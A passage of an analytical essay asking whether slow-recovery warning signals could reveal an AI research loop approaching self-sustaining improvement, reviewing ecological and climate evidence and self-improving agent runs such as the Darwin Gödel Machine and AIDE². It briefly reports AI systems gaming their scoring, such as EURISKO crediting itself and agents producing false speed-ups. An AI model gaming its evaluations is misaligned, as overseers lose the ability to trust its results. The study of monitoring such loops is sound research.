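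Given one record from each group, picking the one whose indicator had the stronger trend identified the approaching epidemic only slightly more often than a coin toss would. The indicators were nearly always right when vaccination drove a common disease towards elimination, so that R fell to 1 from above. Those records covered 470 years and five million people, which gave the indicators an advantage, but autocorrelation still worked well in a faster version with elimination in about 28 years. As in Parag and Donnelly's simulations, the scarcity of cases below the threshold is probably an important reason the indicators did worse for approaching epidemics than for elimination.

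Other simulations are more encouraging. *Anticipating the emergence of infectious diseases* (Brett, Drake and Rohani, 2017) found good support for the signals across a range of models. *Detecting critical slowing down in high-dimensional epidemiological systems* found slowing before measles-like diseases returned, even in simulations with detailed age groups and social networks. Vaccination in these simulations fell from 92 to 70 per cent over 15 years. Brett (2020) trained a learning algorithm on simulated epidemics, and when applied to real records, it detected the return of mumps in England four years ahead. However, in *Early warning signals do not predict a warming-induced experimental epidemic*, Jarvis-Cross, Kirk and colleagues (2025) set off a laboratory epidemic by raising the temperature, and the signals failed to predict it.

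A research loop that becomes self-sustaining also crosses the threshold from below, so O'Regan and Drake's results on emergence are the relevant ones. A large AI company has far more events to count than their simulated town, so the bigger problem is how long a disturbance takes to fade.

### How long an AI research loop takes to recover

In Burtsev's model, the disturbance is a small lead in capability. Below the threshold, the dominant root of the characteristic equation is negative, and its size is the recovery rate. The recovery time is approximately

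T ≈ (1 + vσ · R_AI · τ) / (vσ · (1 − R_AI))

where vσ is the rate at which research gets harder and τ is the generation time. Burtsev's reference values give a vσ of about 0.083 a year, so that further progress becomes about 9 per cent harder each year. The table compares this with a much faster pace at which progress becomes 2.7 times as hard each year. The generation time is half a year in both cases.

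| vσ, per year | R_AI | Recovery time, years | Autocorrelation from month to month |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.083 | 0 | 12 | 0.993 |
| 0.083 | 0.5 | 25 | 0.997 |
| 0.083 | 0.9 | 125 | 0.999 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.920 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 2.6 | 0.968 |
| 1 | 0.9 | 14.5 | 0.994 |

Recovery times are long because a company that makes a lucky discovery keeps it. Its lead in capability shrinks only because the next discoveries are harder. Even with no feedback, monthly autocorrelation is already between 0.92 and 0.99, so it has little room to rise. At the reference pace, increasing feedback from zero to nine tenths of the threshold changes it by 0.006.

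Faster research shortens the recovery time T, but however large vσ becomes, T can't fall below τ/ln(1/R_AI). With a half-year generation time, that minimum is nearly nine months at an R_AI of 0.5 and almost five years at 0.9. Reducing it further would require a shorter generation time.

### Two years of monthly scores

Suppose an analyst has 24 monthly scores and the true autocorrelation, α, is 0.9. The standard error of the estimated autocorrelation is roughly √((1 − α²)/n), where n is the number of scores, or about 0.09. The estimate is also too low on average. The analyst has to estimate the steady level from the same 24 scores, and a long excursion from it shifts the estimated level in the same direction, so the scores seem to return to the steady level sooner than they do. The usual approximation for this bias is −(1 + 3α)/n, or about −0.15.

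The analyst would therefore typically find about 0.75, which implies a recovery time of three and a half months instead of the true nine and a half. The bias can also cause a false alarm. With 60 monthly scores, the bias shrinks to −0.06, so an analyst who recalculates the autocorrelation as the record grows would see it rise from 0.75 to 0.84 even though the loop had not changed. Windows of constant length avoid this problem, but each contains fewer points than the full record.

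The precision of an estimated recovery rate depends on how many recovery times the record covers. Measuring more often barely helps, because daily scores of something that changes over years mostly repeat one another. Estimating the rate to within 50 per cent (one standard error) requires a record about eight recovery times long, and getting within 20 per cent requires about 50. At the faster pace in the table, eight recovery times are 21 years when R_AI is 0.5. Telling an R_AI of 0.5 from one of 0.9, with the dividing line two standard errors from each, would take about 60 years at that pace and more than 600 at the reference pace, provided nothing else changed in that time.

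The yeast experiment was feasible because Dai and colleagues could grow replicate populations. Five days is shorter than one recovery time for yeast near its threshold, but following 46 populations for five days each provides 230 days of data, or about 33 recovery times.

### A curve that keeps rising

All of this theory describes fluctuations around a steady level, whereas AI capability keeps rising. The mathematics can still apply, because Burtsev's equation tracks a lead over the path that capability would otherwise have taken, and that lead can fade or grow even if the path never levels off. But the derivation assumes that the gain, the hardening and the speed of research change slowly compared with the lead.

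That assumption fails in Burtsev's own weakly supercritical scenario. R_AI starts at 0.75, where the recovery time is about 50 years, and passes 1 in just under three. An initial lead would have faded by only about 5 per cent by then, so the slowing would not have had time to become detectable. More generally, Dakos and colleagues say the signals work only if conditions push a system towards its threshold slowly. Speed also mattered in the experiments reported in *Including trait-based early warning signals helps predict population collapse*, where the prey of single-celled predators declined at different rates. The best indicators, scored as the share of true alarms minus the share of false ones, reached about 0.7 when prey declined slowly and 0.6 when it declined fast.

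A sudden breakthrough would give no warning. In Burtsev's model, a new architecture can raise the limit of the current research approach, which increases R_AI at once. For example, at a capability of 0.3, raising the limit from 1 to 1.5 would increase R_AI from 0.7 to 1.2.

The analyst also has to estimate the path capability would have taken without the disturbances, by smoothing the data. If the smoothing spans a tenth of a five-year record, as in the pasture example, the estimated path absorbs most fluctuations that last much longer than half a year, including the slow recoveries that are supposed to be the warning sign. With less flexible smoothing, changes in how fast staff and chips grow stay in the data and look like slow recovery.

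Shocks to AI research also tend to last. A new data centre, for example, raises output for years. *Deep learning for predicting the occurrence of tipping points* (2024) notes that when shocks are correlated over time, they cause part of the measured autocorrelation. A company that began to buy chips in larger, less frequent batches could therefore seem to be nearing the threshold.

Capability indices also have gaps between model releases, which an analyst who wants monthly data has to fill. Dakos and colleagues warn that interpolation can create spurious correlations. If releases come every six months and the analyst joins them with straight lines, five of every six monthly values are interpolated. The autocorrelation would be high regardless of the loop's behavior, and it would change whenever the company changed its release schedule.

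For these reasons, the autocorrelation of a company's capability scores would be poor evidence about R_AI even if it rose as the theory predicts.

### Loops that turn in hours

Automated loops in which an AI agent rewrites its own code fit the theory better. If one cycle takes an hour and the reproduction number is 0.9, the recovery time after a disturbance is about nine and a half hours. An experimenter can also hold the underlying model and the computing power constant.

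An experimenter can start many copies of the loop from the same point. Dai and colleagues subtracted the daily average of all their yeast populations from each population's value to get its deviation. The same method would work for agents whose performance is still rising, because subtracting the average of the copies would remove the upward trend they share. This would avoid the need for smoothing and remove most of the bias caused by short records. If the true autocorrelation were 0.9, 20 copies run for 24 cycles each would estimate it with a standard error of about 0.02, compared with 0.09 for two years of monthly scores from one company.

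The total gain from the improvements accepted in each cycle is a better measure than the score of the best version so far. That score can never fall, so a copy that gets ahead keeps its lead even if its improvements don't lead to further ones. The underlying model will keep finding some improvements however little the agent's code has changed, and these act as a constant outside input to the total gain. Below the threshold, fluctuations around the resulting level should fade by the factor m each cycle. Above it, they would grow, and a copy that happened to get ahead would pull further away from the others.

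The experimenter could also disturb some copies, for instance by removing one working improvement, and time how long they take to catch up with the untouched ones. *Slow Recovery from Local Disturbances* proposes something similar for ecosystems, where disturbing a small area is safer than disturbing the whole. A company could try this on its own research by giving one team extra computing power for a month and tracking its lead over comparable teams. But that lead would take months or years to fade, and the other teams would probably copy whatever the first one found.

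A loop that only rewrites an agent's code can run out of useful changes within days, which would alter the reproduction number partway through the measurement. The result also applies only to the loop tested. An experimenter could still repeat the measurement with each new model, much as Dai and colleagues did at each dilution factor. If recovery took four cycles with one model and ten with its successor, the reproduction number would have risen from about 0.78 to 0.90.

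## How often the slow-recovery signals have been wrong

Most early tests of slow recovery as a warning sign used systems that researchers already knew were heading for a transition. These tests can reveal missed transitions but not false alarms, because every signal counts as a success. Since about 2012, ecologists and climate scientists have tried to measure both kinds of error. Their results are much less encouraging than those of the laboratory experiments with yeast and cyanobacteria.

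### Where to set the alarm

Someone who tracks the trend in variance or autocorrelation has to decide how strong a trend should trigger an alarm. The receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve shows the trade-off between misses and false alarms by plotting the share of real transitions detected against the false alarm rate at every possible cut-off. A useless indicator flags the same share of stable systems as of deteriorating ones at any cut-off, so its curve is a diagonal line. A better indicator's curve rises further above the diagonal. The area under the curve is the probability that a randomly chosen deteriorating system has a stronger trend than a randomly chosen stable one, which is one half for a useless indicator. O'Regan and Drake's indicators for emerging epidemics had areas only slightly above one half.

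Boettiger and Hastings (2012), in *Quantifying Limits to Detection of Early Warning for Critical Transitions*, drew ROC curves for three records: a simulated population in an increasingly toxic environment, one of Drake and Griffen's water flea populations, and an Antarctic ice-core record of a past glaciation. Boettiger and Hastings fitted two models to each record, one stable and one moving towards a tipping point, and generated 500 new records from each model. For the simulated population, a cut-off on the trend in variance that flagged 25 of the 500 stable records caught 125 of the 500 moving towards a tipping point. A cut-off that caught 450 of them also flagged 245 stable records.

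| Original record | Data points | Detected by variance, at 5% false alarms | Detected by model comparison, at 5% false alarms | False alarms from variance, at 90% detection | False alarms from model comparison, at 90% detection |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated population | 40 | 25% | 61% | 49% | 55% |
| Water fleas | 16 | 5% | 34% | 81% | 35% |
| Glaciation | 121 | 5% | 100% | 93% | 0% |

Drake and Griffen could see the signals in their experiment because they had many populations and a reference group. With only one population and 16 data points, rising variance did no better than chance at a 5 per cent false alarm rate.

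The model comparison tests which of the two fitted models makes the record more probable. It did better in most of these tests, but those same two models generated the records, so the tests were about as favourable to it as they could be. Its perfect score on the glaciation data shows that 121 points are enough to tell the two models apart, but not that the real climate passed a tipping point.

These simulations also assume that shocks are unrelated to one another. In 2012, Perretti and Munch simulated ecosystems with noise as strong as in real ecological data, and the standard indicators performed poorly. *Quantifying resilience and the risk of regime shifts under strong correlated noise* (2022) uses that result to argue for replacing the indicators with a direct estimate of how strongly a system returns to its steady state. The indicators probably have the same problem in AI research, since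 its shocks also tend to last.

### Lakes, seas and plankton

In *Do early warning indicators consistently predict non-linear change in long-term ecological data?* (2016), Burthe, Henrys and colleagues examined 126 records of 55 groups of organisms, from plankton to seabirds, in British lakes and the North Sea. The records covered 39 years on average. The team looked for turning points, where a long-term trend began, ended or changed direction, and checked whether variance or autocorrelation had given a warning in the ten years before.

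For variance, Burthe and colleagues found 170 cases with a warning, a turning point or both. Only 16 of these (9 per cent) were warnings followed by a turning point, while 53 per cent were warnings with no turning point and 38 per cent were turning points with no warning. So about 15 per cent of warnings were followed by a turning point, and about 20 per cent of turning points had a warning. For autocorrelation, 19 of 152 cases were warnings followed by a turning point, which was about 21 per cent of warnings and 24 per cent of turning points. These figures don't give a false alarm rate in the usual sense, because the study did not count periods with neither a warning nor a turning point.

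The match in timing between warnings and turning points was statistically significant at the usual 5 per cent level in two of the 35 records that had turning points, about as many as chance alone would produce.

This test was harsh because a fish population that stops growing has a turning point but hasn't necessarily lost stability, so the indicators may have had nothing to detect. Gsell, Scharfenberger and colleagues (2016) ran a more favourable test in *Evaluating early-warning indicators of critical transitions in natural aquatic ecosystems*. They chose five lakes with well-documented sudden shifts and used what ecologists knew about each lake to decide which quantities to analyse. Lakes should also suit the theory, since *Early Warning Signals in Ecological Time-Series* rates shallow lakes as the ecosystems where theory gives the strongest reason to expect slowing down.

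Gsell and colleagues calculated four indicators for each of 16 records and found that 44 per cent of the 64 trends did not go in the expected direction. Autocorrelation rose in ten records and the standard deviation in nine, but both rose together in only five. Two unrelated indicators with those success rates would both rise in five or six records by chance. Only three of the 64 trends stood out from simulated stable records more than half the time. The study included no comparable lakes without a shift, so it can't provide a false alarm rate either.

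Scheffer, whose work helped popularize the signals, responded in Resource (2017) that no one can ever predict a shift, because chance plays a part in it. Scheffer now preferred to call the signals "indicators of resilience". This is a more modest claim, because a system can lose resilience for years without crossing a threshold.

In *Early warning signals have limited applicability to empirical lake data*, O'Brien, Deb and colleagues (2023) included the stable cases that earlier studies lacked. They studied nine lakes, using 44 records that led up to a transition and 242 that did not. They prepared the data in whichever way gave the best predictions for the lakes with transitions, so their results should overstate how well the indicators work. The table shows results for the most consistent indicator, which pools information from several species, and for EWSNet, a machine-learning model trained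 to recognise approaching transitions.

| Method | Data | Transitions detected | False alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most consistent indicator | Monthly | 62% | 51% |
| Most consistent indicator | Yearly | 70% | 48% |
| EWSNet, unscaled | Monthly | 92% | 80% |
| EWSNet, unscaled | Yearly | 88% | 94% |
| EWSNet, scaled | Monthly | 12% | 23% |
| EWSNet, scaled | Yearly | 8% | 3% |

EWSNet nearly always sounded the alarm when trained on unscaled data and hardly ever did when trained on scaled data. Both versions stayed close to the diagonal of the ROC curve, which means they performed close to chance. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that the unscaled version could still be useful where missing a transition is worse than intervening needlessly. That suggestion has some merit for monthly data. With yearly data, however, the alarm went off more often in stable lakes than in changing ones, so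 someone that worried about missing a transition might as well intervene in every lake.

The usual sliding-window method, applied to single species, was right only 29 per cent of the time on yearly data. That is worse than chance, though the uncertainty range just reaches 50 per cent.

The signals may have been wrong partly because the kind of transition they assume is uncommon. O'Brien and colleagues tested the animal and plant plankton of each lake separately, and only four of the 18 combinations of lake and plankton type met their criteria for a critical transition. *Tipping points in complex ecological systems* (2026) cites a large meta-analysis in which threshold responses to small changes in conditions were rarely detectable. This would make the errors weaker evidence against the theory, but it doesn't help anyone who has to use the signals, because people watching a lake usually learn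 what kind of transition it was only afterwards, if at all.

### Collapses that happened by chance

Selecting records because they end in a collapse can create false evidence for the signals. *Early Warning Signals and the Prosecutor's Fallacy* (Boettiger and Hastings, 2012) compares this with a California criminal case from the 1960s. A mathematics instructor testified that fewer than one person in 12 million would match the culprit's description, and the court convicted a defendant who did. The state's supreme court reversed the conviction in 1968. Even if a match is very unlikely for any one innocent person, a city of millions can contain several innocent people who match.

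Boettiger and Hastings simulated a population that usually returns to a steady level but dies out if it falls below a threshold. They kept all conditions constant, so there was no approaching instability to detect. In 266 runs the population collapsed anyway, after an unlucky series of births and deaths. They analysed the data from just before each collapse, as a researcher studying a historical collapse would. In these data, variance and autocorrelation tended to rise more than in the simulations as a whole.

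A population can cross the threshold by chance only if many steps in a row take it away from its steady level. During such a run, each value is close to the one before and far from the average, which raises both indicators even though recovery from disturbances has not slowed.

These populations did collapse, but when the warning appeared, each was still strongly drawn back to its steady level, and most other populations in the same position would have recovered. An observer who acted on every such warning would therefore usually have been wrong. Boettiger and Hastings also fitted a model that explicitly includes an approach to a tipping point, and they found no significant approach in any of the 266 cases. They caution that this method could still be subject to the same bias.

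Searching for slowing recovery at the AI companies with the most dramatic jumps in capability would risk false positives, because a chance run of good results before a jump would also look like slowing recovery.

### The dispute over the Atlantic circulation

The best-known attempt to use slowing down to date a future event concerns the Atlantic meridional overturning circulation (AMOC), a system of ocean currents that carries warm surface water north and returns cold water at depth. Simulations suggest that the AMOC can collapse. There was already some reason to doubt that such a prediction would work, because in 2010 Ditlevsen and Johnsen had searched an ice core for warning signs before the abrupt warmings of the last ice age and found none. They concluded that random fluctuations had probably set off the warmings, which would make them very hard to predict.

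Ditlevsen and Ditlevsen (2023), in *Warning of a forthcoming collapse of the Atlantic meridional overturning circulation*, reached a very different conclusion about the present. Instruments have monitored the circulation continuously only since 2004, so they used sea surface temperatures south of Greenland as a substitute. They subtracted twice the global average from the 1870–2020 record to remove the effect of global warming. Variance and autocorrelation, calculated over 50-year windows, rose above their normal range around 1970 and stayed there.

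Ditlevsen and Ditlevsen got a date by assuming that the circulation is approaching a particular kind of bifurcation and that conditions are moving towards it at a constant speed. Their preprint put the most likely date at 2057, with a 95 per cent range from 2034 to 2128. The published version, *Warning of a forthcoming collapse*, gives the range as 2037 to 2109.

Their own calculations also show that the rise in variance gives a useful warning for only about three decades. With the values they estimated, a 50-year window of data can detect the rise only from about 47 years before the threshold. From about 16 years before it, a random fluctuation is likely to cause the collapse before another window of data could accumulate. Detecting the rise in autocorrelation requires a window of about 75 years at the point where 50 years are enough for variance.

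Ben-Yami, Morr and colleagues (2024), in *Uncertainties too large to predict tipping times of major Earth system components*, argue that historical data can't support an extrapolated tipping date even if a tipping point is approaching. They object to the assumptions behind the extrapolation, because the date changes if the approach speeds up or slows down, and the past record can't rule that out. They also object to the data, because the coverage of ocean measurements has changed over time and researchers have filled the gaps in different ways.

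A change of instruments can make recovery look slower when it isn't. In 2023, Smith and colleagues studied satellite records of vegetation that combine several instruments and found that differences in the instruments' noise can bias both variance and autocorrelation. Measurement errors lower the autocorrelation, so it rises when a less noisy instrument replaces an older one, even though the vegetation is recovering as fast as before.

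Researchers can partly check the signals by simulating a collapse in a climate model and looking for them beforehand. In *Early warning signals of Atlantic Meridional Overturning Circulation collapse*, the signals became significant after about 550 years of simulated data, 250 years before the collapse. This supports the theory, but gives less support to using a 150-year record. *Physics-based early warning signal shows that AMOC is on tipping course* applied the usual method to several 300-year periods before a collapse in another model and found no consistent increase in the signals.

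*Reconciled warning signals in observations and models imply approaching AMOC tipping point* (2025) found declining stability in the eastern subpolar North Atlantic in both observations and models. The two match only in model runs with more warming than the Paris climate agreement allows. The paper infers that models make the Atlantic overturning circulation (AMOC) look too stable. The mismatch could also mean that the observed signal has another cause.

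Lohmann (2026), in *Predicting tipping points*, reviews this evidence and considers it highly uncertain. Searches of a simulated collapse found about as many regions and variables with falling variability as with rising variability, and observations from neighbouring regions also disagree. If researchers keep searching until they find a signal, they will eventually find one by chance. Lohmann also points out that the indicators appeal to people because they need no detailed model, but that it takes a detailed model to tell whether confirmed slowing down precedes a large change or a small one.

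The case for predicting a collapse date is therefore weak. The case that the circulation has lost some stability is stronger because it needs fewer assumptions, but it also depends on an indirect record whose quality has changed. Ben-Yami and colleagues' criticism doesn't show that the circulation is safe.

### Crossings that give no warning

Slow-recovery signals can miss a transition even when the data are good. A random shock can set off a transition without any slowing beforehand, and probably set off the ice-age warmings. A system may also lack the instability that the theory assumes. Hastings and Wysham showed in 2010 that ecological models with complex dynamics can shift suddenly without any rise in the usual indicators.

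Even when recovery slows, the slowing may not appear in the quantity people measure. In some food-chain models, the predator's numbers give no warning before it dies out, although a signal may appear among the young of its prey. Lohmann reports that in several climate models, the total flow of the Atlantic circulation, which seems the obvious thing to monitor, gives no warning before a collapse. Similarly, a headline AI capability score could give no warning while recovery slowed in a narrower measure, such as training efficiency.

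Fast-changing conditions cause another type of miss. Lohmann simulated 10,000 runs of a simple system while pushing it steadily through a tipping point. Averaged across the runs, variance and autocorrelation rose sharply, but only long after the system had passed the threshold, shortly before its state visibly changed. When Lohmann estimated the indicators from single runs, which is all that real data provide, the rise in variability was much smaller, and removing the trend from each window made it smaller still.

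In 2022, Dablander and colleagues found that the indicators generally fell before Europe's second wave of COVID-19, when theory predicted that they would rise. The first wave was still dying away when conditions changed again, so its decline dominated the data and the fluctuations shrank with it. This was worse than no response, because falling indicators would have reassured people just as the reproduction number was climbing back towards 1.

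Something similar could happen in AI research. Suppose a company adds many staff and chips at once, and its output fluctuates widely at first and then settles. The variance of its output would fall even if the research loop were moving closer to the threshold.

### Attempts to do better

Defenders of the signals reply that many of these tests used the weakest version of the method, which applies one indicator to one record of an undisturbed system. The easiest improvement is to combine indicators. *Early Detection of Ecosystem Regime Shifts* tested several indicators on a major shift in the central Baltic Sea. Some gave a clear warning and others gave a weak one or none, so the paper recommends using several methods together.

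Counting any positive indicator as a warning raises the false alarm rate, while requiring several to agree causes more misses. In Gsell and colleagues' lakes, at least one of the four indicators moved in the expected direction in 14 of 16 records, one fewer than would be expected if each trend were an independent coin toss. Pooling species before calculating the indicators seems to help a little. In O'Brien and colleagues' yearly data, the best pooled method was right 71 per cent of the time, compared with 67 per cent for the best single-species method. The uncertainty range for the pooled figure, 47 to 87 per cent, includes the 50 per cent expected from a coin toss.

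The signals have been more reliable in deliberate experiments. In *Early Warnings of Regime Shifts*, researchers added top predators to a lake over three years to destabilise its food web, while monitoring an untouched lake next to it. Signals appeared more than a year before the food web completed its transition. The neighbouring lake helps to rule out causes such as the weather, which would have affected both. One pair of lakes is too few to estimate error rates, but together with the yeast and cyanobacteria experiments, the result suggests that the theory is sound and that the main difficulty is applying it to uncontrolled records.

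Trained classifiers are the most active area of work. In 2021, Bury and colleagues trained a neural network on a large set of simulated transitions, and it outperformed variance and autocorrelation, including on some real records. The EWSNet results show that this advantage can easily disappear on unfamiliar data. Its developers recommend adapting EWSNet to each lake, but O'Brien and colleagues did not, so their test may understate how well it can perform. However, adapting it requires simulations that resemble the lake, and anyone who has those already has a model that might predict the transition directly. *AI for a Planet Under Pressure* (2025) reports that such methods detect tipping points successfully in artificial data but that researchers have scarcely tried them on real data.

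More recent tests, such as Jarvis-Cross and colleagues' laboratory epidemic, haven't changed the picture much.

### Failures to expect in AI data

Short records are the most obvious problem that AI data share with ecological data. Suppose an analyst knows that the autocorrelation of a company's monthly scores used to be 0.75 and wants to find out whether it has risen to 0.9, which would mean that the recovery time had almost tripled. With 24 monthly scores and a false alarm rate of 5 per cent, the earlier approximations for the bias and standard error imply that the analyst would detect this rise only about 15 per cent of the time. In practice the old value would also be an estimate, which would make detection harder.

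Changing benchmarks are the equivalent of changing instruments, and AI researchers change them far more often than climate scientists replace satellites. If V is the variance of the true fluctuations, α their autocorrelation and E the variance of the measurement error, then

measured autocorrelation = α × V / (V + E)

Suppose α is 0.8 and the error is as large as the fluctuations, so that E equals V. The measured autocorrelation is then 0.40. If the index's maintainers now include four times as many benchmarks, with independent errors of the same size, E falls to a quarter of V and the measured autocorrelation rises to 0.64. This would look like slower recovery, even though the loop had not changed.

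Better measurement raises autocorrelation but lowers the total variance, here by 38 per cent. Real slowing raises both, so requiring both to rise would prevent this false alarm. But this requirement would cause real slowing to be missed when benchmarks become too easy, because scores bunch just below 100 per cent and their variance shrinks whatever the loop is doing.

Rapid change is probably the most serious of the three, because better data can't fix it. In Lohmann's simulation, the approach to the threshold lasted about 15 times as long as the system's initial recovery time, and the warning still came too late. In Burtsev's weakly supercritical scenario, the approach lasts only about a seventeenth of one recovery time.

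## What short self-improvement runs by AI agents show

Loops in which an AI agent rewrites agent code are the closest thing to a laboratory version of an automated research loop, because experimenters can rerun them from the same starting point with the same model and budget. The agents change only the harness, or scaffolding, which is the code around a model that controls its prompts, tools and memory.

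A self-improvement run shows feedback only if the improved agent is better at making the next improvement. A rising score is not enough evidence of this, because the model can keep finding useful changes for days without any of them leading to another.

### Letting the improved agent do the improving

*Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) set the pattern for most later runs. It is named after the Gödel machine, a theoretical program that rewrites itself only when it can prove that the rewrite helps. The Darwin version tests whether a rewrite helps instead of requiring a proof.

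The program starts with one simple coding agent that can run commands and edit files. In each iteration, the program picks a parent from an archive of earlier agents, favouring those with high scores and few working offspring. A separate model reads the logs of a task the parent failed and suggests one change, which the parent makes to its own code to create a new agent. The new agent first attempts 10 tasks from SWE-bench, a benchmark of real software problems. If it passes that stage, it attempts 50 more, and the best agents attempt another 140. Every agent that can still edit code enters the archive, even if it scores worse than its parent, because a poor version sometimes leads to a good one.

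After 80 iterations, the best agent solved 50 per cent of its SWE-bench tasks, up from 20 per cent at the start. On Polyglot, a benchmark that covers several programming languages, the score rose from 14.2 to 30.7 per cent. Zhang and colleagues also ran a control in which the original agent made every change.

| | Improved agents make the changes | Original agent makes every change |
|---|---|---|
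| Best score on SWE-bench | 50% | 39% |
| Best score on 50 Polyglot tasks | 38% | 28% |
| New agents that could still edit code | 51.3% | 32.5% |
| Cost of one SWE-bench run | $22,000 | $10,000 |

The Polyglot comparison is the best evidence from agent runs that improved agents make better improvers. Three runs with self-modification averaged 40.7 per cent, with a standard deviation of 2.3 points, so bad luck alone probably doesn't explain the 28 per cent scored by the control, which had a fixed improver. Both versions had 80 iterations, but the self-modifying one cost more than twice as much. With the same money, the control might have closed part of the gap, though probably not all of it, since its gains tapered off early. Even at face value, the result shows only that there is some feedback, which a subcritical loop also has.

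Much of the improvement process also stayed fixed, including the human-written rules for choosing parent agents and the human-written prompt that produced each suggestion. *Hyperagents* (2026) extends the system so that agents can also edit the procedure they use to propose changes.

Counting offspring in the archive doesn't give a meaningful reproduction number, because the experimenter decides how many offspring there will be. An archive that grows from one agent always has one fewer parent–child link than it has agents, so the Harris estimate, which divides links by agents, depends only on the archive's size. About 41 of the 80 new agents could still edit code, which gives an estimate of 41/42, or 0.98. For the control it is 26/27, or 0.96. In these runs, the gain for a given budget is a better measure than the number of offspring.

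An agent's benchmark score is a poor guide to its ability to improve. *Huxley-Gödel Machine* (Wang, Piękos and colleagues, 2025) compared each agent's own score with the best score among its descendants. In the Darwin Gödel Machine's archives, the correlation was 0.29 on SWE-bench and 0.38 on Polyglot. For a similar system called SICA, the correlations were 0.44 and 0.27, respectively. An agent's own score therefore accounted for at most a fifth of the variation in its best descendant's score.

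The Huxley-Gödel Machine instead scores an agent by the combined test results of the agent and its descendants. If together they passed 60 of 100 tests, the agent's estimate is 0.6. This estimate had correlations of 0.78 and 0.63 with the best descendant's score, even though Wang and colleagues excluded the branch containing that descendant to avoid circularity. Some of the advantage probably comes from pooling more tests, which would make almost any estimate more accurate.

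A descendant may also perform well because of the code it inherited rather than its parent's skill at editing. To separate these two causes, experimenters have to give different agents the same code to improve.

### The luckiest variant wins

Suppose an agent solves half the tasks in a 200-task test and produces 20 variants that are no better. The standard error of each variant's score is √(0.5 × 0.5 / 200), or 3.5 points. The highest of 20 independent draws from a bell curve is on average 1.87 standard errors above the mean, so the best variant will appear 6.6 points better than its parent.

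| Tasks in the test | Apparent gain, best of 5 | Apparent gain, best of 20 | Apparent gain, best of 80 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 7.5 points | 12.1 points | 15.7 points |
| 200 | 4.1 points | 6.6 points | 8.6 points |
| 500 | 2.6 points | 4.2 points | 5.4 points |

These figures treat every task as a coin toss. In practice, agents always solve some tasks and never solve others, which reduces the noise. If only 40 per cent of the 200 tasks were uncertain, the best of 20 would appear 4.2 points better.

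In the Polyglot results, the gain was nearly a third smaller on the full benchmark than on the 50 tasks that guided the search. The score on those 50 tasks rose from 14 to 38 per cent, a gain of 24 points, compared with 16.5 points on the full benchmark. The agent that the Huxley-Gödel Machine found gained 8.2 points on the tasks used in its search and 5.3 points on unseen tasks from a related benchmark. Most of the gain remained in both cases, which means the agents had really improved. The evidence for differences between methods is weaker. The Huxley-Gödel Machine scored 56.7 per cent and its Darwinian predecessor scored 53.3 per cent in the same comparison, a difference of two tasks out of 60.

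An improvement can also work on new tasks but fail to carry over to a new model. In tests by Zhang and colleagues, Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved 59.5 per cent of tasks in the harness that had evolved on SWE-bench, up from 19 per cent in the original harness. But the harness that had evolved on Polyglot raised two other models' scores by only 1.3 and 1.2 points. A company that replaces its model every few months could lose such gains each time.

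AIDE², Weco's system that ran unattended for eight days, hides the scores it uses for selection. Srikanth, Zhao and colleagues (2026) describe its two nested loops in *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents*. In the inner loop, an agent improves code for research tasks within a fixed budget, guided by a public score. In the outer loop, a second agent rewrites the first agent's code, and the system keeps the rewrite only if the new agent's results score the highest so far on private data.

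Hidden grades make cheating, an old problem in this field, harder. A Chinese-language introduction to self-improving AI, *AI是如何一步步学着改进自己的？* (赵志民, 2026), describes how a rule in the 1981 program EURISKO earned a near-perfect rating by adding its own name as a discoverer of what other rules had found. In AIDE², the share of test cases with false speed-ups fell from 55 to 32 per cent over the run, although there were only 38 cases. But hiding the grades doesn't remove luck, because the outer loop still picks the highest grade.

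The eight-day run tried 99 rewrites and accepted seven, which raised the grade from 0.703 to 0.778. A production agent that Weco's engineers had built scored 0.749. Two repeat runs accepted two and four rewrites. Seven successive improvements may sound like a chain in which each made the next possible, but a loop that accepts every new record will accept some by chance. If 100 grades arrive in random order, the kth is the highest so far with probability 1/k. The expected number of records after the first grade is therefore

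1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/100 ≈ 4.2

The three runs accepted 4.3 rewrites on average, and about one random sequence in nine would contain seven or more. Some rewrites had bugs and received no grade, which lowers the expected number slightly. The calculation holds whether the grades differ because of luck or quality. The runs therefore accepted as many rewrites as one would expect if the rewrites did not build on one another.

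The timing of the records is more encouraging. Chance alone would produce most records early and about two after the tenth rewrite, but the eight-day run had five after that point. Better still, the final agent beat the original on four outside benchmarks not used in selection, and matched or beat Weco's engineered agent on all four. The agent accepted at step 47 did better than the final one on two of them, so it is unclear how much the later rewrites added.

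However, the engineered agent made every rewrite in the eight-day run. Each accepted version became the starting point for the next rewrite but was never used to do the rewriting. So the run shows that an automated loop can improve an agent, but it couldn't have shown that improved agents are better at improving agents.

Luck can also make a loop look stalled. AIDE² doesn't grade the current best agent again, so an agent that got a lucky grade keeps it. If that grade is three points too high, a rewrite that is really two points better will usually lose. The final agent's code includes a penalty meant to keep it from choosing solutions that scored well by luck. Srikanth and colleagues replayed the agent's choices and found that the penalty had never changed one, because it doesn't affect how the solutions rank.

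### When a loop stalls

A subcritical loop slows down because each improvement contributes less to the next. But progress also appears to slow when the test becomes too easy. The University of Cambridge's *The Red Queen hypothesis* (2026) describes this as a common limit on self-improving agents, whose improvement slows or stops once they have learned everything a fixed test can measure.

Suppose an agent's odds of solving a typical task double every cycle. Its score rises from 50 per cent to 67, 80, 89 and then 94. The gain per cycle shrinks from 17 points to 5, which looks subcritical, even though its odds improve by the same factor each time.

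The archive keeps the old versions, so an experimenter can tell the two explanations apart by scoring every version again on harder tasks. If later versions now beat earlier ones that they tied with on the old test, the old test was the limit. If they still tie, the loop itself has probably stalled. Restarting the loop with a stronger model in the harness would then show whether the frozen model was the cause. A stall caused by the frozen model would still be real for this loop, but it would be weak evidence about a company's research loop, in which the model changes too.

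*who evaluates the evaluator* (University of Cambridge, 2026) describes a system, built on the Huxley-Gödel Machine, that improves the evaluators along with the agents. This may keep the search going, but scores from a changing evaluator aren't comparable over time, so checking whether the gains are growing also requires a fixed set of hard tasks.

Some recent results may already reflect a shared limit. Huxiu's *递归自我改进* (2026), a Chinese-language review of the field, reports that a system called ELITE raised an agent's score on SWE-bench Pro, a newer version of the benchmark, from 60 to 85.6 per cent. In the same comparison, the Darwin and Huxley-Gödel machines reached 86.7 and 88.3 per cent. ELITE finished close to them even though, unlike them, it doesn't use task scores to guide its search. Either the three methods are about equally good, or the test or the model limits how much their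 scores can differ.

### What a round of improvement costs

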